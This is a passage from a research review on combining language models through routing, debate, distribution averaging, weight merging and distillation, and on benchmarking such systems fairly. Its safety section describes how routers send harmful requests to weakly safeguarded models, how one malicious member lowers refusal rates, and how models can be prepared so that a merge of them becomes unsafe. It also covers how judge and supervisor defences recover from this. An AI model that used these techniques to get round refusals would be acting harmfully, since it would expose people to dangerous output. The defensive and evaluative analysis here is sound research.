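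Feng and colleagues also report a 7.7% lead over debate, multiagent finetuning and Sparta on three datasets. They ran Sparta for three rounds of 500 prompts, compared with eight rounds of 1,000 in the original experiments, which may have lowered its scores.

### Where the loop did worse

Averaging token distributions was the worst method. In the specialist pool, it averaged 42.9 across the tasks, compared with 53.4 for routing, 52.7 for merging and 50.3 for debate. With text-only distillation, the averaged system's score on MMLU-redux fell from 73.7% to 27.1%. With a mixture of teachers, its score on MATH fell from 68.1% to 46.2%, and the average member's score fell from 77.4% to 62.0%.

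When distillation is repeated in a loop, a weak teacher can do lasting damage because the students it harms make up the next teacher. Choosing the best round on a validation set limits this damage only if the original models are among the candidates, and the falling scores suggest they were not. Developers should keep the original models and stop if the first round produces worse ones.

Gains also depended on the type of pool and task. With routing and debate, the specialist pool gained 19.6% and the general pool 10.0%. Gains averaged 16.8% on reasoning, 12.7% on knowledge and 7.5% on question answering.

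### When the students become alike

Training every model on the same answers can remove the differences that made combining them useful. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If distillation raises each model to 76% but leaves all three making the same errors, the vote is also right 76% of the time, which is worse than before even though each model has improved.

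In the specialist pool, the members' scores moved closer together. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, their standard deviation fell from 7.13 points to 0.36 with routing and text-only distillation. On TruthfulQA it fell from 5.49 to 0.50. The member and system scores in the table are nearly equal, which suggests that the models had little more to gain from being combined, although equal scores don't prove that they fail on the same questions. The general models' scores stayed further apart, with a standard deviation on MATH of 10.2 points before the loop and 9.7 after it.

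Feng and colleagues address this problem by training each student on equal parts of answers from the composed system, the strongest member and the student itself. The strongest member is closer in skill to the student than the composed system is, which may make its answers easier to learn from, and the student's own answers should preserve its speciality. Students trained on this mixture did 4.67% better on average than students trained only on the composed system's answers.

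With merging, the mixture seems to help the system more than its members. On TheoremQA, it raised the merged system from 27.8% to 33.5% but the average member only from 33.0% to 34.3%. On MMLU-redux, however, the merged system fell from 73.9% to 71.3%. It is unclear whether greater diversity caused the gains, since the mixture also gave the students an easier teacher. With routing, the standard deviation on BIG-Bench Hard was still only 0.49 points. On-policy distillation did better than the mixture, for both members and systems, on all four tasks where Feng and colleagues compared them, but they tested on-policy distillation only with merging.

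Using several teachers doesn't guarantee variety either. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) shows that averaging K equally noisy teachers divides the variance of their errors by K if those errors are uncorrelated. If the errors of every pair of teachers have a correlation of ρ, the share of the variance that remains is ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. With three teachers, 33% remains if the errors are uncorrelated and 73% if the correlation is 0.6. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues warn that using one teacher can make a student's answers more uniform, and that the similarity they found between models limits what extra teachers can add.

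*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) found that even in a single model, repeated training on its own selected outputs makes other correct solutions harder to recover. Its remedy keeps the majority answer as the training signal but also rewards new ways of reaching it. A simple way to check a pool for this loss is to count, before and after each round, the questions that only one model answers correctly. If that number falls quickly, another round will probably add little.

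### Distilling debates into smaller models

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had several copies of one large model debate, then trained smaller models on the reasoning. They favoured debates in which a model corrected its own mistake, and checked the outcomes against known answers. The smaller models improved by 4.8% on average and performed nearly as well as the full debate. The most consistent method also trained a reward model to score each reasoning step.

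The number of debaters mattered less than the size of the student. A student with 0.6 billion parameters gained nothing from adding debaters beyond five and sometimes got worse, while one with 8 billion kept improving slightly with 10 and 20. Luo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model could not absorb the varied reasoning of so many debaters.

Most of the teachers had 27 or 32 billion parameters, so part of the gain may come from having a larger teacher rather than from the debate. Training the same students on the larger model's solo answers would separate the two effects. Some gains were also very small. Training on data from AgentVerse, a different procedure for organizing the models, raised an 8-billion-parameter student's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 88.5% at best. Fine-tuning on the reasoning of debaters from different model families raised one test score from 69.1% to 69.7%.

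### Specialist teachers for large models

Some companies now train a group of specialists only to distill them into the model they release. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation for this purpose. Developers copy one checkpoint and train each copy with reinforcement learning in a different field, such as mathematics or programming. The original checkpoint becomes the student, which writes an answer to each prompt, and the specialist in the prompt's field supplies the target probabilities. The specialists never exchange text, so the teacher is in effect a router that always sends the prompt to the right specialist.

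Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 0 is the starting student and 1 is the relevant specialist, the distilled model scored 0.937. Joint reinforcement learning on all fields scored 0.882, task arithmetic 0.857, fine-tuning on the specialists' text 0.824, and plain weight averaging 0.328. In the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, the distilled model matched or beat the specialists on five of seven tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same approach with more than ten teachers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it with twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. Solar's developers keep one teacher at a time on the graphics processors and store the rest in ordinary memory. Only one teacher scores each answer, so adding teachers doesn't add scoring work.

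Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, dispute that on-policy distillation is worth the extra computation. They tuned each method separately on four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and used only successful teacher answers. On-policy distillation and training on text reached nearly the same accuracy, but the on-policy method took 14.8 to 23.1 times as much processor time in training. Well-tuned text training should therefore be the first attempt for a small student. However, in one set of tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, the student trained on text lost 3.0 points on tasks outside the specialists' fields, while the on-policy student lost 0.8. Xie and colleagues did not test models as large as Ma and colleagues' or Solar's, so their result may not hold at that size.

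Distillation can also fail when student and teacher have too little in common. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter student learned well from a finance teacher trained with reinforcement learning, but poorly from medical and tool-use teachers fine-tuned on examples. Starting the student from a weighted merge of the teachers helped. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also starts from a merge, and adds a frozen copy of the merge as an extra teacher so that the student keeps its existing abilities.

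### What distillation means for the single-model dispute

If one 8-billion-parameter model can learn more than half of what three models and a switcher gained together, it lacked those abilities because of its training rather than its size. This weakens the argument that users must run several models to get the benefits of combining them, at least for skills that show up in the training answers.

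Several models still produced those answers. Using several may have been convenient rather than necessary, because one model can also generate many attempts and train on the best. Another alternative is to train one model on all fields together. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model, this joint training recovered 102% and 100% of the specialists' gains in the two settings. Ma and colleagues found a shortfall of about 12% at 30 billion parameters. Even if separate specialists are no more accurate, they let teams work in parallel and choose their own training settings.

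Distillation is a poor substitute for a pool when the models are kept separate for reasons other than accuracy. A hospital that trains a public model on its private model's answers would risk exposing patient records. A pool built to represent different communities also loses its purpose if the student model learns only one joint answer to each question.

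## Safety failures in composed systems

A composed system can give harmful answers even if each of its models passed a safety test alone. The way the models exchange information determines which models' safeguards affect the final answer, and one model with weak safeguards may be enough to make that answer harmful. Most of the experiments used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

### How each level can lose a refusal

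A router designed to pick the cheapest adequate model may send harmful requests to the model least likely to refuse them. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and a small Mistral model with weak safeguards. The routers sent most of a set of harmful prompts to Mistral, presumably because the prompts looked easy. Mistral complied, although GPT-4o refused the same prompts when they were plainly worded.

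Some companies train routers to consider safety as well. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested this with 44 models and 393 harmful requests. On categories of request missing from the router's training, the system gave harmful answers 8.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the single model that had looked safest in training. With smaller pools of models, the gain was even smaller, and in most tests the router sent every unfamiliar request to that same model.

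When models exchange text, a model that would refuse a user's request may instead be asked to improve another model's answer to it. In MoCo, Feng and colleagues found that mutual revision worked well for mathematics and reasoning but had difficulty with CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline, such as unsafe or unanswerable ones. Summarizing adds another risk, because if four models decline and a fifth answers, the fifth model's answer is the only content to summarize.

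When a system combines its models' token distributions, the probability of a refusal depends on the formula it uses. Suppose two careful models each begin a refusal with probability 0.95, and a careless one with probability 0.05. Averaging the three gives 0.65. Multiplying them and rescaling gives 0.95, because the careless model cancels out one careful model and leaves the other's probability unchanged.

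Merging weights can weaken refusals in all later answers, and it leaves no separate careful model to object.

### One malicious model among six

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a malicious member at all four levels. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into five specialists and added a sixth model that deliberately gave wrong or unsafe answers. They made this sixth model in four ways, two that changed its weights and two that changed only its behaviour at run time. They tested two methods of collaboration at each level on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and instruction following.

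The table gives the average of their published scores and the CocoNot score, both as percentages. The first number in each cell is for the five honest models, and the second is for the pool with whichever malicious model damaged that score most.

| Level | Method | Average of ten datasets | CocoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Language model as router | 60.7 / 49.3 | 56.8 / 36.8 |
| Choosing a model | Graph network as router | 54.5 / 36.4 | 61.3 / 16.8 |
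| Passing text | Debate | 57.8 / 54.2 | 29.8 / 20.0 |
| Passing text | Mutual feedback | 46.3 / 43.0 | 29.6 / 14.8 |
| Combining token distributions | Averaging | 48.7 / 50.0 | 49.9 / 45.4 |
| Combining token distributions | Contrasting the best and worst models | 43.8 / 40.6 | 51.9 / 52.1 |
| Combining weights | Greedy soup | 54.7 / 54.7 | 44.4 / 43.0 |
| Combining weights | DARE and TIES | 61.1 / 58.2 | 54.9 / 52.9 |

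Routers suffered most, because they leave the whole answer to one model. Yang and colleagues report a worst drop of 35.0% for the graph router and 8.1% for DARE and TIES. The drops calculated from the published scores are 33% and 5%, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the routers are clearly the most vulnerable in both sets of figures. Part of their larger loss comes from the experiment's design, because only the routing and text methods were tested against all four kinds of malicious model. Against the two kinds used at every level, both routers still lost about 14%.

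Yang and colleagues conclude that deeper collaboration is more robust. Averaging limits how much each model affects the result, and greedy soup rejects any model that lowers the validation score. That filter catches only the failures that the validation set measures, so a model that is good at mathematics but handles harmful requests poorly would pass a mathematics test. The conclusion also fits poorly with the contrast method's drop from 56.5% to 22.0% on GSM8K.

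Even without a malicious model in the pool, debate and mutual feedback scored about 30% on CocoNot, roughly half what the routers achieved with the same five models. Some of that gap may come from the routers choosing the models best at declining requests. Still, the gap for debate is much larger than the ten points it lost to the malicious model.

More malicious members did more damage. With five of them in the pool, scores fell by 88.0% on CocoNot and 58.9% on GSM8K. In a separate pool of models from several families, one malicious member lowered the GSM8K score in five of eight settings. Some results look erratic. For example, adding one kind of malicious model raised the graph router's score on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, from 51.5% to 77.7%, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

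### What the defences recovered

Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. The first operates within the pool, where debating models vote to exclude suspicious members and routers sometimes use their second choice. The second uses an outside supervisor, either a language model acting as judge or a reward model, which scores each member's initial answer and disables the members with the lowest scores.

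On average, the defended systems reached 95.3% of their original performance, and supervisors did better than the pool's own defences. On CocoNot, the average was 89.2% and the worst case about 75%. These percentages are the defended score divided by the original score, so a system that had lost little would be close to 100% even without a defence. The graph router's CocoNot score fell from 61.3% to 16.8%, and a judge raised it to 48.4%. This counts as 79% recovery, although the judge restored 71% of the lost points.

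Some systems with a malicious member and a defense scored higher than the same systems with only honest models and no defense. On programming, mutual feedback scored 64.3% before the attack and 87.9% with a malicious member and a judge. The judge must therefore have done more than remove the malicious model, perhaps by also excluding weak honest ones. The right comparison would be a pool of honest models that also has a judge.

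The defences must first identify the malicious model, but a benign model that is poor at the task can also score low. A malicious model that misbehaves only on rare requests might never score lowest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the malicious models they tested may not represent more adaptive ones. They did not test defences for systems that combine token distributions or merge weights.

### Refusals after a merge

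Before *Among Us*, a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, had shown that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. According to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), someone can also prepare models that each refuse harmful requests when tested alone but produce an unsafe model when merged, with harmful response rates of up to 85.4%.

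Ordinary merges of aligned models often still refuse harmful requests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair from five task-specific models with an aligned ancestor. The ten merged models complied with almost none of the plainly worded harmful requests, but such requests are the easiest test. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes failures that are easier to miss, in which a merged model's answer stays below a toxicity classifier's threshold for refusal but has moved away from what the safest source model would write.

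A merged model can also keep refusing harmful prompts but lose the ability to judge how harmful they are. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on four levels and the other to refuse harmful prompts. They then merged the two with equal weights, using four methods.

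| Model | Correct grades | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The fourth method, a form of interpolation, gave almost the same results as the plain average. Random guessing would get 25% of the grades right, so the merged models were probably refusing or answering in another format. The table may understate how well they still recognize harm. But a service that sorts medical questions by urgency can't use a model that no longer produces grades, even if it still recognizes harm.

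The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so opposing directions do not explain the result. The refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its changes were four to five times as large in each layer. When Choudhary and colleagues matched the amount of data, DARE and TIES kept 20.0% of grades correct but refused only 29.2% of harmful prompts, about the same as the original model. The size of the changes therefore seems to matter, although plain averaging still lost the grading ability. The larger changes happened to favour refusal in this experiment, but an unsafe model with larger changes could dominate a merge in the same way.

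Several fixes keep the merged model close to a safe one. Fine-tuning an aligned model for a new task can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced this effect and improved task performance, without extra safety data. SafeMERGE, described in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, merges only selected layers. *AlignMerge* limits how far merging can move the model on a measure of alignment, and reports that this avoids blanket refusals of legitimate questions.

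### A base model inside a deployed system

A base model has not been trained to refuse requests. In Switch Generation, it takes turns generating text with its aligned version, and the risk depends partly on which model writes first. Suppose the switcher gives the base model the first patch in 20% of answers, and the base model starts to comply with harmful requests 90% of the time. Then 18% of harmful requests get a compliant opening from the base model. Reserving the first patch for the aligned model would prevent this, but the base model could still take over after a refusal and answer the request.

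Merging an aligned model with its base model carries a similar risk. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed aligned and base versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B in proportions from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on a toxicity test fell towards the base models' scores of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and for Qwen stayed between 60% and 62%.

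The paper argues that the base model is a "Safety Floor" because anyone can already download it and a merge is at least as safe as the base model alone. But a developer's users would otherwise have used the aligned model, so for them the merge should be compared with that model. The claim that no merge can be less safe than the base model also needs testing. A base model is bad at following instructions, including harmful ones. A merge could keep the aligned model's ability to follow instructions but lose some of its refusals, which would make it more useful for harm than either parent. The flat knowledge scores do not rule this out, because they measure knowledge and not refusals.

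### Finding the member at fault

How easily a failure can be traced to one model depends on how the models are combined. With a router, a log shows which model answered. A debate leaves a transcript, but one model may make the first false statement and another may repeat it. If the system combines the models' distributions, every model contributes to every token. If the models are merged, the output contains no record of the individual models.

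Removing one model at a time may not show which one caused a failure, because faults can interact. If models A and B both introduce the same falsehood, it persists when either is removed, so neither appears to be the cause. If the system fails only when A and B are both present, removing either one fixes it, and each appears to be the cause. Testing every combination in a pool of ten models would mean testing 1,023 combinations, each several times because sampling is random.

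It is hard to tell how a merged model will behave by inspecting its internals. Choudhary and colleagues searched for the attention heads each model needed. These heads are the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. The merged models relied on four to eight heads, out of 104, that neither parent had needed. They also kept about half or more of the heads the grading specialist needed, yet could no longer grade. Choudhary and colleagues caution that their search finds only one of several workable sets of heads, so some of the new ones may be artefacts of the search.

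### When models catch one another's errors

Using several models can also make a system safer. If three reviewer models each miss 10% of unsafe answers independently, and any one of them can block an answer, only 0.1% of unsafe answers get through. However, the system also blocks more harmless answers. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of them, again independently, the three together block 14.3%.

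This benefit requires the reviewers' misses to be independent. Checking the reviewers two at a time does not show how often all of them miss the same unsafe answer. If each misses 10% of unsafe answers and each pair misses 4% together, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Errors in the answer key would count as failures by every model, and with only 17 cases, a few such errors would noticeably inflate the rate. Joint failures on safety may also follow a different pattern from those in mathematics.

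Models from different suppliers do not necessarily make independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that more capable models tend to make similar mistakes, that this tendency was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and that changing the architecture might not be enough to prevent it.

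Safety also depends on how the system handles disagreement among its models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. A safety system can instead let a minority of models block an answer, but its developers then have to show that it doesn't block too many harmless ones.

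### Checks before release and after each replacement

A developer should run these checks on the finished system, with the settings that users will get.

1. Send it harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Compare both refusal rates with those of each member alone. In Bhatti and Vaddina's pool of 44, the least harmful model refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.
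2. Keep some categories of harmful request out of all training and tuning, and use them only for the test. Choose the single model for comparison without looking at the test results.
3. Force each path that the system could take. Send harmful requests to every model the router can select, and let any base model write at every point where the switcher could allow it.
4. Have people read answers that score just below the safety classifier's threshold.
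5. Give the reviewers answers with known faults and count how often all of them miss the same one. Add a deliberately faulty model to a test copy of the pool and see whether the supervisor excludes it.
6. Record the version of every model, the router's choices and any intermediate text. Keep the ingredients of a merge and the last version that passed.

The number of tests limits what a result with no failures can show. A system that fails on 1% of harmful requests would still pass all 300 independent tests about 5% of the time.

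Replacing one model in a composed system requires repeating the full set of safety tests. A router may have learned to rely on the old model's strengths, and a new reviewer may miss the same failures as the remaining models. If the system merges model weights, changing one of the merged models produces a new model that has not been tested.

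## Testing whether a composed system is worth its cost

Published comparisons often give a composed system more attempts, more validation examples or more computation than the single model, and any of these could raise its score even without a second model. Studies that hold them equal are rarer and show smaller, less consistent gains. The broadest comparison of methods so far used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The equal-budget studies include much larger models, but most of the systems they test combine copies of one model rather than different models.

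### A fair comparison

Every system should get the same examples for tuning and the same amount of computation for both training and answering. The comparison should include four baselines, because each one tests a different explanation for why the composed system performs better.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The best single model, chosen on the validation set | Picking the right member would have been enough |
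| That model sampled repeatedly, with the same vote or judge | The gain came from extra attempts |
| That model fine-tuned on the same validation examples | The gain came from learning the task or its answer format |
| A larger single model that costs as much to run | The computation would have done more good in a bigger model |

The composed system can win such comparisons. Fine-tuning on the same 200 examples did much worse than Model Swarms on GSM8K, for instance.

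Chance can also produce a gap between two systems' scores, and a given gap is more likely to arise by chance when the systems differ on more questions. Suppose a composed system gets 620 of 1,000 questions right and a single model gets 600. If they differ on only 50 questions, with one right and the other wrong, the composed system must have got 35 of those right and the single model 15. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If they differ on 400 questions, the split is 210 to 190, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about a third of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the two totals. When a method involves training or search, chance can affect those steps too, so researchers have to repeat the whole procedure several times, not just the final test.

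### MoCo's comparison of methods

Feng and colleagues published the MoCo library in January 2026 and have since revised the accompanying paper. The main results cover 24 of the library's 26 methods on 11 datasets in six domains. Pool 1 has three specialists fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Pool 2 has three general models, the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

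Feng and colleagues report that combining models beat the best single model in 61.0% of settings. In their published domain scores, combining models won 132 of 234 comparisons, or 56%. The difference may come from counting each dataset separately. Combined models won exactly half of the comparisons in pool 1 and 66% in pool 2. A second run of the best single model would also beat the first about half the time, though by small margins. Some of the recorded wins are also very small, such as ExPO's 0.775 against 0.774 on mathematics in pool 1.

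The size of the gains is more informative. The table gives the published averages for some of the methods, and the same averages without the instruction-following domain. LLM Blender uses one model to rank the pool's answers and another to combine the best of them. A dash means the method cannot run on models with different architectures.

| Method | Pool 1, all domains | Pool 1, without instruction following | Pool 2, all domains | Pool 2, without instruction following |
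|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.572 |
| Model Swarms | 0.729 | 0.693 | – | – |
| Sparta | 0.707 | 0.648 | 0.658 | 0.651 |
| Greedy soup | 0.603 | 0.642 | – | – |
| LLM Blender | 0.550 | 0.626 | 0.694 | 0.656 |
| Heterogeneous Swarms | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.657 |
| Graph router | 0.565 | 0.599 | 0.644 | 0.654 |
| Switch Generation | 0.493 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.550 |

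Instruction following has so much influence on the average because Feng and colleagues take scores from a reward model, which have no fixed limits, and rescale them to run from about 0 to 1. After rescaling, the best single specialist scores about 0.37, Model Swarms 0.91 and Sparta 1. Instruction following accounts for half of Model Swarms' lead over the best single model in pool 1 and about two thirds of Sparta's. Without it, Sparta is less than one point ahead of greedy soup, which needs no training.

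The specialists also had unusually low starting scores. Before rescaling, their best score on instruction following was 1.4, while the best single model in pool 2 scored 8.4 without any collaboration. Model Swarms raised pool 1 to 8.5 and Sparta raised it to 9.7. Since the specialists descend from a member of pool 2, the two methods may mostly have restored abilities that specialist fine-tuning had damaged. The score is also easy to raise. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop*, Feng and colleagues raised a similar pool's average on one of the same datasets from 1.8 to about 15 by training each specialist on the pool's joint answers.

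Switch Generation scored below the best single model in pool 1 but above it in pool 2, with 0.625 against 0.582. That lead depends on instruction following, where it had the highest score of any method. Across the other five domains, it scored about two points below the best single model, mainly because it solved only 39.5% of the programming problems. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither pool suits the method, which was designed for a base model and its aligned versions.

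Pool 2 provides better evidence that combining models can help. Four different methods, including a router, gained about eight points over the best single model, even with instruction following excluded. Some of that gain could still come from choosing the right member. On programming, the graph router solved 79.0% of 114 test problems and the best single model solved 61.4%, a difference of 20 problems. A router doesn't write better answers, so another member must have solved most of those problems. The published comparison omits the other single models' scores. If the best single model it reports is the same one in every domain, a developer could have had much of the gain by using a different member for programming.

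The comparison includes only one of the four baselines, the best single model. Some methods search or train on validation sets of 50 to 2,000 examples that this baseline never uses, and others take several times as much computation per answer. Each result is a single number without a margin of error. On 114 programming problems, a score near 60% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a lead of four or five problems is weak evidence that one system is better.

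MoCo's creators also devised several of the methods in it, including Model Swarms, Sparta, Heterogeneous Swarms and Switch Generation. The library is not a reproducibility study, and the comparison used default settings throughout, so a low score may not reflect the original method. Researchers usually know best how to run their own methods, which could help explain the two leading scores in pool 1. But Switch Generation did poorly in pool 1, and LLM Blender, which other researchers devised, had the highest average in pool 2.

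### Problems that no member solved

Feng and colleagues also report "collaborative emergence". On average, the composed systems solved 18.5% of the problems that none of pool 1's three models had solved. In further tests, the averages were 15.8% for question answering, 14.1% for safety and 17.6% for programming. They conclude that new skills emerge when models work together.

The models in these experiments choose their tokens partly by chance, so one that fails on a problem may solve it on the next attempt. Suppose each of three models solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, independently. All three fail on

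0.8³ = 51.2%

of such problems. One fresh answer from any of the three then solves 20% of those failures, which is more than the reported average, and no collaboration has taken place.

Real test sets also contain problems that the models can never solve. Suppose 50 of 100 problems are like this, and each model solves each of the other 50 with a probability of 20%. All three models then fail on the 50 unsolvable problems and, on average, 25.6 of the others. One new attempt at each of these 75.6 problems solves about 5.1 of them, or 7%. A system that makes six new attempts at each and can recognize a correct answer solves 25%. Debate, ranking and search all give the pool of models further attempts, so luck from extra attempts could account for anything from a small part of the reported figure to all of it.

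The figures are even harder to interpret for multiple-choice questions. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, well above the 15.8% reported for question answering. Models that have all missed a question may share a misconception and do worse than random guessing on the next attempt, so 15.8% could still be an improvement, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell.

Sparta solved 38.1% of the "impossible" programming problems, and Model Swarms solved 28.6%. These percentages match 8/21 and 6/21, which suggests that the set had only 21 problems.

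The measure also ignores questions that a single model gets right but the composed system gets wrong. On safety, contrasting the best and worst models' token probabilities solved 27.0% of the questions that every member had missed, the highest rate of any method. But its overall safety score was less than two points above the best single model's, so it probably got fewer of the remaining questions right than that model did.

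A better test would give each member 50 attempts before calling a problem impossible. A problem that each of three models solves 2% of the time would go unsolved in all 150 attempts only 5% of the time, and one that each solves 20% of the time would almost never go unsolved. The researchers would then compare the composed system with new, separate answers from the same models, using the same number of calls. The emergence claims for Model Swarms and Heterogeneous Swarms need the same control, as does the claim in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop* that the loop helps solve 66.5% of the problems on which the initial models and systems struggled.

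### One strong model sampled six times

In a mixture of agents, several models answer a prompt and another model, the aggregator, writes a single answer based on theirs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of GPT-4 Omni's 57.5%. They attributed the result to the combined strengths of different models.

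In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models had to be different. They took a two-layer version of the mixture, in which six models wrote answers, and replaced all six with repeated samples from the strongest one, WizardLM-2-8x22B, while keeping the same aggregator. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, the mixture scored 59.1%, and the repeated samples scored 65.7%. Repeated sampling therefore improved on the single model by about twice as much as the mixture did.

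The pool was easy to beat because its models differed so much in quality. The other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9% alone, and including them lowered the average quality of the answers that the aggregator read. Repeated sampling also scored only 0.6 points higher than Wang and colleagues originally reported for their own system.

A second experiment used three specialists of more similar overall strength, one each for general knowledge, programming and mathematics. Li and colleagues tried 13 mixtures, each with six answers. The table gives percent accuracy for the mixture with the best average, one answer from the right specialist, and six answers from that specialist. The same general model aggregated the answers in both six-answer systems.

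| Set-up | MMLU-redux (general knowledge) | CRUX (reasoning about code) | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right specialist, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 | 61.7 |
| Best mixture, six answers | 65.8 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Right specialist, six answers | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 | 62.7 |

Li and colleagues present this as a win for using one model, which it is on any one task. Across the three tasks, however, the winning set-up uses three different models and requires each question to be labelled with its task, so it is a composed system with a perfect router. Without those labels, when one model had to handle everything, six samples from the programming specialist averaged 59.7%, slightly below the best mixture. The experiment is stronger evidence for choosing between specialists than for doing without them. A single answer from the right specialist beat every mixture's average with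 about a seventh as many calls.

Diversity did have value when quality stayed the same. Li and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to about 70 sets of answers for each task:

system accuracy = α × average accuracy of the answers + β × their diversity + constant

One unit of quality or diversity here is a standard deviation, a typical difference between sets. On MMLU-redux, an extra unit of quality was associated with 2.6 more points of accuracy, and an extra unit of diversity with 1.8 more. The figures were 4.5 and 1.4 on CRUX, and 4.7 and 2.8 on MATH. Adding a different model therefore raises accuracy only if it doesn't lower the average quality much.

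Even a well-matched pair gave mixed results. Alone, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both score about 66% on MMLU-redux. Combining three answers from each gave 70.7%, between the 69.0% from six Qwen answers and the 71.3% from six Llama answers. In another test, Li and colleagues combined 30 Qwen answers and then added a second model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about two points, while adding a model five points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

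### Teams of copies on equal budgets

Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a single model can also use extra computation by reasoning for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared this with dividing the same number of reasoning tokens among several copies of the model. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions that require linking several facts. In the sequential team, one copy plans the steps, others carry them out in turn, and a last one writes the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and two datasets.

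| Limit on reasoning tokens | One model | Sequential team | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully, though the sequential team and debate did better than the single model. At 1,000 tokens, the single model had a clear lead. At 10,000, it was level with debate and with the judged answers, so for those two designs the title's claim holds only at moderate budgets. The single model still reached this accuracy with far fewer tokens, since it had almost stopped improving by 1,000.

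For Gemini 2.5 Flash with a 1,000-token limit, Tran and Kiela also report which questions each system answered correctly. Of 1,175 questions, both the single model and the sequential team answered 265 correctly, the single model alone answered 124, and the team alone answered 72. Two equally good systems would very rarely split 124 to 72 by chance. Because of those 72 questions, a perfect judge choosing between the two answers would score 39%, compared with 33% for the single model. The team's visible reasoning was about twice as long, because Gemini often stopped well short of the limit when working alone.

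Tran and Kiela support the result with a theorem, the data processing inequality. If one copy reads a text and passes a message to another, the message cannot contain more information about the right answer than the text did. The theorem describes an ideal reader that makes full use of the text, but real models fail to use some of it. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text with random tokens, the sequential team did better than the single model. The theorem also gives little reason to reject a pool of different models, because a second model may contain a fact that the first lacks and the question does not supply.

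Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams on longer tasks that involve tools, such as searching the web or repairing software. They ran 260 configurations with nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used only one model in each configuration. Teams performed 0.3% worse on average than a single copy of the same model, but results ranged from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse.

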